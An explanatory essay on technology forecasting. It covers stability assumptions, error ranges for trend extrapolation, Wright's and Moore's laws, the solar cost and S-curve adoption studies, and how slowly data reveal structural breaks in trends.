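# Stability assumptions in technology forecasting, and when forecasts should guide decisions under rapid change

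## What forecasting and foresight assume about stability

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost or how widely people will use it. Energy analysts forecast the price of solar panels, chip companies forecast the density of transistors, and a growing group of researchers forecasts the abilities of artificial intelligence. They all have data only from the past, so they must assume that something will stay the same. In a price forecast, this may be the current price, the speed at which the price has been falling, or the mechanism that makes it fall. Every forecast contains a stability assumption of this kind, whether or not the forecaster writes it down.

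Exploratory foresight is the main alternative to forecasting. Its practitioners describe several possible futures, usually without saying how probable each one is, and use them to prepare plans or find weak points in existing ones. The usual advice to forecast where things are stable and use exploratory foresight where they change fast has some merit, but it conflates speed with instability.

### What goes in and what comes out

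A forecast is a statement of what will happen, by when and with what probability. Its great merit is that anyone can score it once the date arrives. Bishop (2010), in *Teaching about the Future*, treats it as an inference, much like a historian's inference about a battle that nobody alive saw. The inference depends on evidence and on assumptions, and Bishop calls the assumptions "more important and more suspect than the data". In one of Bishop's examples, satellite instruments recorded a loss of ozone for most of the 1980s, but scientists wrongly assumed that the instruments were decaying and set the accurate readings aside.

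A forecast can miss because its central estimate is off or because its stated range is too narrow. Showing that a forecaster's ranges are too narrow takes more than one outcome, since one in ten outcomes should fall outside a 90% range.

Exploratory foresight also starts from trends. Its practitioners add judgements about what might redirect those trends, often from people with a stake in the outcome, and produce a handful of contrasting scenarios. Nobody can score these scenarios as they would a forecast, because they don't predict which future will occur. They fail when the actual future resembles none of them and the plans tested against them fail. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, call the choice of any small number of scenarios "ultimately arbitrary". They add that people gravitate to stories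 about one dramatic event, so the scenarios tend to omit changes that build up slowly.

Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. Bishop counts describing alternative futures as part of forecasting, and Burke, a foresight consultant, writes that the discipline exists to "forecast, not predict".

### Two traditions

People were writing about technological forecasting before the Second World War. *Forecasting Technological Progress*, by Lafond, lists S. C. Gilfillan's 1937 article "The Prediction of Inventions" in the bibliography to its short history of the subject. Forecasting became a profession in the postwar decades. Erich Jantsch surveyed it for the OECD in 1967, and Robert Ayres published a book on technological forecasting and long-range planning in 1969.

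RAND researchers had meanwhile developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Lempert and colleagues checked eight projections for the year 2000 from an early Delphi exercise, which T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran in 1964. The projections had carried authority because well-informed people agreed on them, but seven had failed, including regional weather control, a universal language and mining on the Moon.

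Foresight began in some of the same institutions as forecasting. By Bishop's account, the first scenario work came out of the Pentagon and RAND in the 1950s, when planners realised that a nuclear war might be over within hours, leaving no time to plan during it. They worked through possible sequences of moves and counter-moves in advance, without claiming to know which would occur. Herman Kahn, then at RAND, called these sequences "scenarios", reportedly borrowing a word that the nearby Hollywood studios had replaced with "screenplay". In France, the political philosopher Bertrand de Jouvenel, whose *L'Art de la conjecture* appeared in 1964, wrote of *futuribles*, the possible futures that could develop from the present. Daniel Bell chaired a commission on the year 2000 for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In a passage later quoted in American Scientist, he described its aim as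 sketching "alternative futures" so that policymakers could see the drawbacks of different choices. Companies also adopted the practice, most famously the oil company Shell.

Forecasting and foresight were never fully separate. In *The Next 200 Years* (1976), Kahn, who gave scenarios their name, combined imagined histories with extrapolated trends in population, resources and output. The book's argument depended on quantities then growing exponentially levelling off, which is a stability assumption about the shape of growth.

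### Level, rate and process

Stability can mean at least three things, and arguments about forecasting often slide from one to another.

A *stable level* means that the quantity stays roughly constant, so the forecast for any later date is today's value, give or take some noise.

A *stable growth rate* means that the quantity changes by the same percentage in each period. If it starts at x and doubles every D months, its value after h months is x · 2^(h/D). On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes, its path is a straight line.

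In a *stable process*, the growth rate may change too, but the rule that governs it stays the same. The most common example in technology is the S-curve, in which adoption is slow at first, then rapid, then levels off. In its simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate equals r(1 − x/K), where x is the current quantity, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. The growth rate falls to 90% of its initial value at a tenth of the ceiling and to 50% at half the ceiling, while r and K stay constant.

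The kind of stability a forecast assumes affects what counts as evidence against it. The large changes in solar power over the past ten years refute the assumption of a stable level, but no serious forecaster of solar power assumes that. Evidence that growth is slowing counts against a constant growth rate, but the slowdown may be what an S-curve implies. A long record of steady growth is weak evidence that the growth will stay steady, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as a true exponential.

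Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, show what forecasters can get from an assumption about process. They used a database of 120 mature technologies to develop a method for forecasting anything that follows an S-curve. They give a 90% probability that solar power's annual output in 2050 will be between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, but it is still a forecast with a date and a probability. It also contradicts scenarios from the main climate and energy bodies, even the most aggressive of which Wagenvoort and colleagues judge too pessimistic about solar. If they are right, those scenarios leave out the most likely outcomes.

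Two forecasters can agree on the average growth rate but disagree about the process that produces it. *Seeing into the Future* compares two models of GDP. One ties the economy to a fixed trend line, while the other lets the trend itself wander, so that each shock shifts the whole later path. Both fit the same data, but their error ranges differ dramatically, and the difference grows the further ahead the forecast extends. The fixed-trend model gives the narrower range and can understate the real uncertainty, although in this case almost all the outcomes from 1990 to 2016 fell inside it.

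### Fast change and unstable change

A quantity that doubles every 7 months goes through about 3.4 doublings in two years and grows nearly 11-fold. One that doubles every 4 months goes through six doublings in the same time and grows 64-fold. Both are very fast by ordinary economic standards, but both are easy to predict as long as the rate holds, because a forecaster needs only the present value and the doubling time.

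There is good evidence that rapid change of this kind can be forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that the costs of many technologies fall exponentially, each at its own rate. They derived a formula for how large forecast errors should be at each distance into the future, and checked it with hindcasts, which forecast past dates using only data from before those dates. After rescaling, the errors for many different technologies followed a single distribution, so the method still applied to technologies that changed faster.

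The problem arises when nobody knows which rate applies, for example when the evidence fits doubling times of 4 and 7 months about equally well.

| Forecast range | Growth if doubling every 7 months | Growth if doubling every 4 months | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 2.4 |
| 24 months | 10.8-fold | 64-fold | 5.9 |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 512-fold | 14.5 |

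The ratio between the two forecasts also grows exponentially, doubling about every nine months. Their disagreement about dates grows more slowly. The faster path reaches 64-fold growth after 24 months and the slower one after 42, and the waiting times for any other milestone have the same 4-to-7 ratio. How bad the uncertainty looks therefore depends on whether a planner needs to know how much growth to expect by a given date or when a given milestone will arrive.

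If the doubling time is instead either 70 or 40 years, the proportional uncertainty about the rate is the same, but after two years the quantity will have grown by only 2% or 3.5%, a difference that would affect few plans. The two paths would take 240 years to lie as far apart as the fast ones do after 24 months. Speed does not make a trend less regular, but it means more doublings in each calendar year, so a given proportional error in the rate leads to a large forecast error sooner. A forecaster of a fast trend therefore needs either a better estimate of the rate or a shorter forecast range.

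### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight had separated change from ignorance a century earlier. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he asked why businesses make profits when perfect competition ought to remove them. He concluded that profit comes from imperfect knowledge of the future, "not change as such". If all changes followed known laws, people could foresee them, contracts would already allow for them, and no profit would be left. Knight also noted that people cope with the world because the properties of things stay fairly constant and because changes happen "in fairly constant and ascertainable ways", which is very close to the difference between a stable level and a stable rate.

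Knight then divided this ignorance into *risk* and *uncertainty*. Risk is measurable because the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases is known, either by calculation or from statistics. An insurer cannot say which house will burn, but with enough houses the losses become a predictable cost. Uncertainty cannot be measured, generally because the situation is "in a high degree unique" and belongs to no such group. Knight made an exception for one-off events whose real probability can be calculated, though this is rarely possible in business.

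In these terms, Farmer and Lafond were grouping technologies. One technology's future is a single event, but a record of how far similar forecasts missed for many other technologies turns part of the uncertainty about it into risk. Somebody still has to judge whether the new technology belongs with the old ones, and statistics on the old ones can't settle that.

Deep uncertainty is a later and broader idea. Lempert and colleagues took the phrase from a talk that the economist Kenneth Arrow gave about climate policy, and supplied their own definition. Uncertainty is deep, in their sense, if at least one of these is unknown to the analysts or in dispute among the people who must decide:

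- the models that describe how a system's variables interact;
- the probabilities to attach to the key variables and parameters;
- the value of the different outcomes.

If everyone accepts that each of the two doubling times has a 50% chance, the situation is one of risk. The forecast should then be a distribution with two peaks, at 11-fold and 64-fold growth. The average, about 37-fold, is a poor basis for planning because neither rate produces it. The uncertainty is deep if nobody can justify the 50%, or if each side picks the probability that supports the position it already favours, as Lempert and colleagues expect interested parties will tend to do. If some of the parties doubt that growth is exponential at all, the dispute is about the model rather than the numbers.

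Knight wrote about what a decision-maker can know. Lempert and colleagues added disagreement between people, including disagreement about which outcomes are desirable, so deep uncertainty in their sense has no fixed connection with the speed of change. Two governments, for example, may accept the same projection of a slowly ageing population and still be unable to agree on which outcome is better. A computing measure that doubles every few months may involve no deep uncertainty over the next half-year.

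### The common rule and its faults

Few sources say outright that one should forecast stable systems and explore fast-moving ones, but Havas (2011), in *Governing policy processes and foresight*, comes close. Havas calls the domain of useful extrapolation "strictly limited" because most technological and business trends can change radically within 10 to 15 years, and recommends foresight as a method that can cope with such change. Demographic trends are the exception, which Havas considers predictable for 40 to 50 years.

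That argument concerns how long trends last, not how steep they are. A trend that holds for ten years will support a two-year forecast, however steep it is. Statisticians have long complained that people confuse the two. Rob Hyndman's essay *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?* lists as a common mistake the belief that forecasts are impossible in a changing environment. Hyndman responds that every environment is changing, and a good model captures the way it changes. According to the textbook chapter *Forecasting data and methods*, quantitative forecasting requires only numerical information about the past and a reasonable assumption that "some aspects of the past patterns will continue".

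The other half of the rule is also unreliable, because forecasts made in calm conditions can be badly wrong. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalled that planning from forecasts had worked reasonably well in the relatively stable 1950s and 1960s, but that from the early 1970s the errors became more frequent and sometimes enormous. The two stable decades had given little warning of this. Population is the standard example of a slow and dependable trend, yet Gordon and Helmer's panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion. That error is weak evidence, because the forecast was the judgement of a general panel and not a demographer's projection, but it does show that a poor method can fail even on a slow-changing subject.

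A harder problem is that planners must already know whether the system is stable before they can apply the rule, and that is itself a claim about the future. Bishop gives the example of a sudden steep rise in some social or economic quantity, which may be a bubble or the middle of an S-curve that will settle at a permanently higher level. People argue about which it is while it is happening, and they find out for certain only if it bursts. Structural breaks, which are lasting changes in a trend, are also much easier to recognize afterwards.

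It makes more sense to assess stability separately for each quantity and over a stated period. This means asking whether a forecast depends on a level, a rate or a process holding, how long it must hold, and what evidence there is that it will. The answers can differ within one field. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find predictive signal in some of the inputs to AI forecasts, such as trends in computing power, which follow from hardware economics. They have much less confidence in dates for artificial general intelligence, by which they mean systems able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasters disagree about definitions, and people with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same data. They advise planners to use such forecasts to build scenarios, and to keep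 extrapolating the trends that warrant it while watching for discontinuities.

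## How a trend forecast turns past stability into an error range

Once a forecaster trusts a growth rate, calculating the central estimate takes one line of arithmetic, but estimating its likely error is harder. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for that error from an explicit model of how technology costs change. The derivation is short and shows exactly where the stability assumption enters.

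### A random walk with drift

The model describes the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, because a constant percentage fall in cost then becomes a straight line. Each year's log cost, y, is last year's plus a constant and a random shock:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

The drift, μ, is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shocks, n, average zero, and their standard deviation, K, measures how irregular the technology's progress is (this K is different from the logistic curve's ceiling K). From 1980 to 2013 solar modules had a drift of −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year, and a K of 0.15, so in a typical year the shock was about as large as the trend.

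Shocks in this random walk model are permanent, as in the GDP model whose trend wanders. Technology forecasters had more often used models with a fixed trend, but Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

To estimate the drift, the forecaster averages the last m annual changes in log cost. The values in between cancel out, so the estimate is the latest log cost minus the log cost m years earlier, all divided by m. The forecast for t years ahead is the latest log cost plus t times the estimated drift.

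### Where the error comes from

Even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would make errors, because new shocks occur every year between the forecast and its target date. The variances of independent shocks add up, so after t years this part of the error has a variance of K²t, where K is the standard deviation of one year's shock.

The forecaster doesn't know the drift perfectly, though. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in it by t. That contributes a variance of K²t²/m. Together they give

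error variance = K²(t + t²/m)

The two parts are equal when t = m, that is, when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. For nearer dates, most of the error comes from future shocks, and for later dates, most comes from the drift estimate. In a 20-year forecast based on five annual changes, the drift estimate accounts for four-fifths of the variance.

The table shows one standard error for a technology as volatile as solar power (K = 0.15). Because the model works in logarithms, each error is a factor by which to multiply or divide the central estimate. The last column includes a correction for autocorrelation, explained below.

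| Years ahead | m = 5 | m = 20 | m = 20, corrected for autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Having twenty past changes instead of five hardly matters for a forecast of next year's cost, but it matters a great deal for a forecast 20 years ahead. The difference at 20 years is larger than the table suggests because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few data points. The errors therefore follow a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution when data are scarce. At 20 years, a 95% range based on 20 changes runs from about a seventh of the central estimate to seven times it. With five changes, the range runs from about 1/64 of the central estimate to 64 times it, which is too wide for most purposes.

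This assumes each shock is independent of the one before. In real cost data, a good year tends to follow a good year, a pattern called autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond allowed for it by letting each annual change include the new shock plus a fraction, θ, of the previous year's shock. When θ is positive, part of each shock carries over into the next year's change, so forecast errors grow faster. They chose θ = 0.63, which nearly doubles the error variance over long periods.

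The paper's forecast for solar modules starts from the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt and uses 33 annual price changes. Its central estimate for 2030 is about 15 cents a watt. With the correction, the probability that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 is about 5%. Without it, the same formula gives just over 1%.

### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on a database of 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene, milk and beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they started from every possible past year, estimated the drift and K from the previous five changes, and forecast every later year for which they had data. This produced 6,391 forecasts for horizons of up to 20 years. Longer windows forecast better, but they chose a short one to get more forecasts for testing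 the error formula.

The errors grew with forecast distance as the formula implies, but with θ at zero the formula gave squared errors about half as large as the real ones. With θ at 0.63, it matched them well at nearly every distance, and the pooled errors fitted the predicted Student distribution. At long distances, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, but this bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

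When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window of past data from 4 changes to 16, the forecast errors shrank by roughly the amount that a constant drift implies. If drifts changed often, the older data would have misled the forecasts, and using only the last few years would have worked better. The result is therefore stronger evidence for a stable rate than a good fit to past data would be.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the formula match the errors, so the match is not a wholly independent test, although a single number had to work across 20 different distances. When they estimated θ from the individual series, they got an average of about 0.25, and the implied error distribution failed their statistical tests. They say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified. They also picked the 53 technologies by looking at each full record, so a technology that improved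 for a while and then got more expensive was less likely to be included. Someone making a real forecast doesn't know in advance whether a technology will follow that pattern.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus three-quarters of the annual rate of improvement. The cost of milk in the United States fell about 2% a year with a K of 0.02, while transistors had a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. The error range for a fast trend is therefore wider in any given year. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

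### What the error range leaves out

The term t²/m covers errors in estimating a constant drift, but the formula doesn't allow for a drift that changes after the forecast. If a technology's annual fall in cost slows from 10% to 5% just after someone makes a 20-year forecast, that change alone will make the forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.7. This is more than the entire standard error of 2.6 in the table for 20 past changes. If the drift keeps changing, squared errors can grow faster than t², so the formula understates them more as the forecast range gets longer.

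The version with θ = 0.63 allows for somewhat more instability than the algebra implies. Farmer and Lafond left several clear structural breaks in the historical data, so the errors they matched include the effects of those breaks. They conclude that the breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts, but this finding is about an average over 53 technologies. Anyone who applies the same error range to a new technology is assuming that its drift will be about as stable as it was for those 53.

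### Progress by the calendar or by experience

The random walk ties progress to time, as Moore's law does. Moore's law was originally Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use the name for the pattern in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The main alternative is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Cost is then proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production and w measures how strongly cost responds to it.

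Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The engineer Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two agree whenever cumulative production grows exponentially, because it then doubles at regular intervals. If log cost falls by *a* each year and log cumulative production rises by *g*, then log cost falls by *w* = *a*/*g* for each unit increase in log cumulative production.

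If a technology's log cost falls by 0.10 a year while its log production rises by 0.25, then w is 0.4, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by 24%. Moore's law and Wright's law fit this history equally well. If production growth then halves, log cost keeps falling by 0.10 a year under Moore's law, but by only 0.05 under Wright's law.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran hindcasts of Moore's law, Wright's law and several rivals on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. One rival, based on economies of scale, related cost to annual production, and others combined two of the laws. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. A good fit followed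 by bad forecasts is a standard symptom of fitting noise. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Wright's law had some advantage in this comparison. It gives the cost at a given level of production, so anyone using it to forecast the cost in a given year has to forecast production too. Nagy and colleagues also found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so Sahal's condition held and the two laws were barely distinguishable in the data. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared individual forecast errors and found that the two laws' errors were similar in size and direction in the vast majority of cases. Agreement between the two laws is therefore very little evidence that a forecast is right.

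Separating them requires a period when production did not grow exponentially, and preferably one when falling costs did not cause the extra demand. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces bought what the fighting required, largely regardless of price, and output rose steeply and then fell. Ford, for instance, began making one model of armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour hours needed per car fell throughout.

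Lafond and colleagues collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity, cost data on more than 500 products, and price indices for ten broad categories. They attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience and to an independent time trend. If the split were equal in the example above, halving the growth of production would slow the annual fall in log cost from 0.10 to 0.075, halfway between the two laws' predictions.

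The equal split is an average, and some products responded to experience much more than others. The study also doesn't show what "experience" consists of. Workers may learn on the job, but firms that produce more may also do more research, and the data can't separate the two. Still, the result matters for anyone who extends a trend in calendar time, because the trend may depend on growth in production, or in effort more generally, that will not continue.

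### Simple trends against experts and detailed models

A trend forecast ignores almost everything that specialists know about a technology, yet it can be more accurate than people or models that use more information. Solar power is the best-known case. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams that build integrated assessment models, which are large simulations of the economy, energy and climate that inform international climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year.

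Over ten years these differences compound. The average projection, a decline of 2.6% a year, implied that costs in 2020 would be 77% of their 2010 level, but they were about 20%. Extending solar's long-run decline of roughly 10% a year would have given a forecast of 35%. That is too high by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.9 for the average projection. An error of 1.8 over ten years is about one standard error in the table above, so a trend forecaster should have allowed for it.

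Some of the modellers' errors came from constraints they added by hand. Many of the models use Wright's law but combine it with limits on how fast solar power can spread and floors below which its cost cannot fall. Way and colleagues found that real costs had repeatedly fallen below these floors, and they know of no evidence that supports them. The modellers call their outputs projections rather than forecasts. Way and colleagues accept that distinction but warn against using the projections as forecasts. They add that the same models do better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

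People remember solar power partly because it did so well, so its success doesn't show that extending a trend usually works. Way and colleagues point out that most technologies have not become steadily cheaper. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, after adjusting for inflation. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. For fuels, Way and colleagues use a different model, in which prices tend to return to a long-run average. Before extending a decline in cost, a forecaster has to judge whether the technology is among the minority that get steadily cheaper.

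A broader comparison also favours trends, though less strongly. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked forecasts for a range of energy technologies against 2019 costs. Some forecasts came from experts asked for probabilities, and others from statistical models of past costs. The models' central estimates were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. The experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models' and, if the 2019 results are any guide, probably too narrow.

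Shared information, herding and vested interests can weaken expert judgement, according to Farmer and Lafond, who cite Richard Albright's 2002 review of past technology forecasts. For several decades, for example, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond still recommend using experts and trends side by side. In a new field, expert judgement may be the only option because there is no past record for a model to extend.

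Meng and colleagues found that nearly all the forecasts they studied, from experts and models alike, underestimated how fast costs would fall. They think the likely cause was structural change across the whole energy sector, as policies and markets shifted together. When the rate of cost decline changes for many technologies at once, their forecasts all miss in the same direction. Spreading investment across several technologies then reduces risk less than their separate error ranges suggest.

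### From costs to adoption

Most of this work concerns costs, which can keep falling exponentially for decades. But adoption has to level off, so forecasting it requires an assumption about the growth process as well as the rate. The diffusion study that Wagenvoort and colleagues released in 2026 is the largest test so far of whether technologies share one growth process.

The researchers began with 1,362 historical series, from canals to mobile phones, and reduced them to 120 technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. The curve that worked best overall has a growth rate of k(1 − (x/L)^β), where k is the initial rate, x is the current level, L is the ceiling and β is about 2/3. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary logistic curve. With β at 2/3, growth slows earlier. The rate falls to 78% of its initial value at a tenth of the ceiling and to 37% at half the ceiling,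 compared with 90% and 50% for the logistic curve. This one shape, with a separate speed, date and ceiling for each technology, accounted for 93% of the variation in the data.

That fit was made in hindsight. In forecasts from the point where a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, the central estimates were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades later. Too many outcomes fell above the probability ranges, so Wagenvoort and colleagues widened them. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), the doctoral thesis that contains the full study, reports that the ranges needed almost no widening for data simulated from the same curve. Real technologies must therefore depart from the model in some way.

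The ceiling of an S-curve is the hardest part to estimate. Wagenvoort simulated S-curves with known ceilings, then used standard methods to estimate those ceilings from only the early data. The estimates were too low, and the bias could last until the technology was 30% of the way to its ceiling. The new method reduces this problem by starting from what is known about the 120 mature technologies. But those are mostly successes, because technologies that failed early seldom leave a long record.

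The central forecast for solar power is about 85 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, nearly three times the electricity the world generated in 2024. In *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) dispute the shape of the curve behind such forecasts. In their national data, wind and solar power grow erratically at first, then take off and accelerate only briefly, until they supply about 3% of a country's electricity. After that, their share rises at a fairly steady pace, typically about 0.7 percentage points a year, with occasional spurts and slowdowns. This description did better than fitted S-curves in hindcasts. They also argue that the fastest growth in leading countries is a reliable upper limit for global growth.

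Both groups tested their methods on past data, and both can be right about it. If countries take off one after another, the world total can grow almost exponentially while each country's growth is nearly linear. The two accounts predict different growth once few countries are left to take off, and by then the forecasts differ by far more than the uncertainty in either group's growth rate. An error range calculated within one account doesn't measure the probability that the other is correct.

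## How trends break and how late the data show it

The error formula for trend forecasts assumes that the average rate of change stays the same after the forecast date, but sometimes the rate changes. Such structural breaks can take several forms, and some make forecasts inaccurate long before anyone can be confident that a break has happened.

### Levels, slopes and curves

After a *level shift*, a quantity is permanently higher or lower but grows at its old rate. After a *slope change*, it grows at a new constant rate. In a *change of curve*, the growth rate starts to follow a different rule, as when exponential growth begins to level off.

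The table gives the factor by which a forecast from the old trend is too high after one break of each kind. Before each break, the quantity was growing by about 22% a year, or 0.20 in natural logarithms.

| Break | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift: the quantity drops 30%, then grows as before | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Slope change: growth halves to 0.10 a year | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
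| Change of curve: growth falls by another 0.02 every year | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

After one year, only the level shift causes a noticeable error, but after ten years its error is the smallest. The error from the change of curve grows from the smallest to the largest over the same period. Breaks can also combine these forms. The best-fitting model in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study of several measures of AI progress, has both a jump and a new slope.

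### One chip, three trends

Whether a trend has broken can depend on what people measure. A processor's clock frequency, the number of cycles it completes each second, used to double about every two years but stalled at around 4 GHz in the mid-2000s. Transistor counts were still growing in 2016, according to a Wikipedia article quoted by the blogger jpluimers (2025) in *Dennard scaling*. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) shows that computers' speed on standard test programs rose by more than 50% a year until about 2004, and more slowly after that.

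Heat made it harder to keep raising clock frequencies. For decades engineers had lowered the voltage as they shrank transistors, so a chip could run faster without using more power per unit of area, a pattern called Dennard scaling. Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives two limits that ended it. Engineers found it hard to go much below one volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip by shrinking them, but they could no longer raise the clock frequency without using more power per unit of area and producing more heat.

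The industry had foreseen part of this. The 2001 edition of the semiconductor roadmap had more than 800 contributors, and Andrew Kahng chaired its design group. In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002) explained that about half of the past gain in frequency had come from giving the chip less to do in each cycle, which could not continue. The roadmap therefore assumed slower growth, from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. But frequency levelled off, and the 2016 figure was about seven times too high.

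This is not a clear case of a failed forecast, because the roadmap's figures were partly targets for suppliers, and Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among its tensions. In the slides, Kahng also warned about power but treated it as a problem for engineers to solve. The 2007 edition added a power limit, restarted the clock-speed projections from 4.7 GHz and capped their growth at 25% per chip generation.

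### Why shifts cause forecast failure

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why economic forecasts sometimes do much worse than a model's past record suggests. A model that leaves out relevant variables already makes large errors on past data, so its error range is wide. If the world doesn't change, its future errors will be about as large as its past ones. The omission alone therefore doesn't explain why forecasts do unexpectedly badly.

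Clements and Hendry attribute most forecast failures to shifts in the average, either of the quantity itself or of its growth rate. After such a shift, even forecasts from a model that was exactly right beforehand tend to miss in the same direction until the forecaster re-estimates the average. Other changes in the model's coefficients that leave the average unchanged make the errors larger without pushing them all in one direction.

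In the random walk model, a slope change is a shift of this kind. A level shift does less harm, because the next forecast starts from the latest value. A fixed trend line does worse after a level shift, because it keeps predicting a return to the old line, however long the quantity has stayed away from it.

In a 1976 critique of the models economists used to compare policies, Robert Lucas had given a reason to expect such breaks. He argued that the relationships in those models summarise decisions people made while expecting a certain policy. If the policy changes, their decisions will change too, and the old relationships may no longer hold. The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In postwar data, low unemployment went with high inflation, so it seemed that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once a government does this, workers and firms come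 to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

The same argument applies to technology. Solar power became cheap while governments were subsidising it, and firms invested because they expected the support to last. A trend fitted to those years can't show by itself what would happen if governments withdrew the subsidies. Lucas wanted economists to build models on people's preferences and on technology, which policy was less likely to alter, but that is little help to someone forecasting technology. The critique also gives no estimate of how much a relationship will change, and some relationships survive large changes in policy. But governments usually announce policy changes, so forecasters can use the critique to start doubting a trend before any new data arrive.

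### The wait for a clear signal

Without a warning like that, forecasters have to rely on the data, and the wait can be long. Suppose that the slope in the random walk model changes by d, while the shocks keep their standard deviation of K. The forecaster averages the n changes since the break and compares the result with the old slope. That average has a standard error of K/√n, so the difference is expected to reach two standard errors when

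n = (2K/d)²

With K = 0.3 and d = 0.15, this takes 16 new observations. If the data are annual, by then the old trend line will be wrong by a factor of about 11, because 16 × 0.15 = 2.4 in natural logarithms. A slope change half as large takes four times as long to show.

For solar modules, with a K of 0.15, a slowdown from 10% a year to 5% would take 36 years to reach two standard errors. Transistors improved much faster relative to their noise, so a halving of their rate would show after about four years. Processor clocks went from doubling every two years to hardly growing at all, a d of about 0.35. Even with a K of 0.2, one or two annual observations would be enough to show the change. People noticed quickly. Keast (2006), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, was already describing the stall in processor speed that September as the first in 35 years.

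The formula underestimates how many observations a forecaster needs. With 16 observations, the *expected* difference is two standard errors, but random shocks leave the actual difference below that about half the time. An 80% chance of exceeding two standard errors requires about 32 observations. Autocorrelation as strong as Farmer and Lafond assumed for technology costs would nearly double either number.

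The formula also treats the old slope as known, but the forecaster has to estimate it from m earlier changes, and the error in that estimate adds to the noise. In the example, the wait of n observations is then given by 1/n = 1/16 − 1/m. It is 24 observations with 48 earlier changes and 80 with 20. With 16 or fewer, the expected difference never reaches two standard errors. A short record before the break therefore makes the break much harder to detect, and Epoch AI gives a short record as a possible reason it found no acceleration on one of its measures.

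Measuring more often doesn't help if the shocks are permanent. Monthly data contain 12 times as many observations as annual data, but the formula also requires 12 times as many, because the monthly slope change shrinks by a factor of 12 and the monthly noise only by √12. If the fluctuations are instead temporary errors around a fixed line, the gap between the old line and the new data grows every period while the noise does not, and four observations are enough in the example. So even an estimate of how long to wait depends on whether the shocks are assumed to be permanent or temporary.

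### Tests for a break

The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows when the break happened, as does Gregory Chow's 1960 test. The test fits the model separately to the data before and after a given date, then checks whether the two fits improve on a single fit to all the data by more than chance would explain. Someone who picks the date where the line on a chart seems to bend and then runs Chow's test will find too many breaks, because random data also contain apparent bends.

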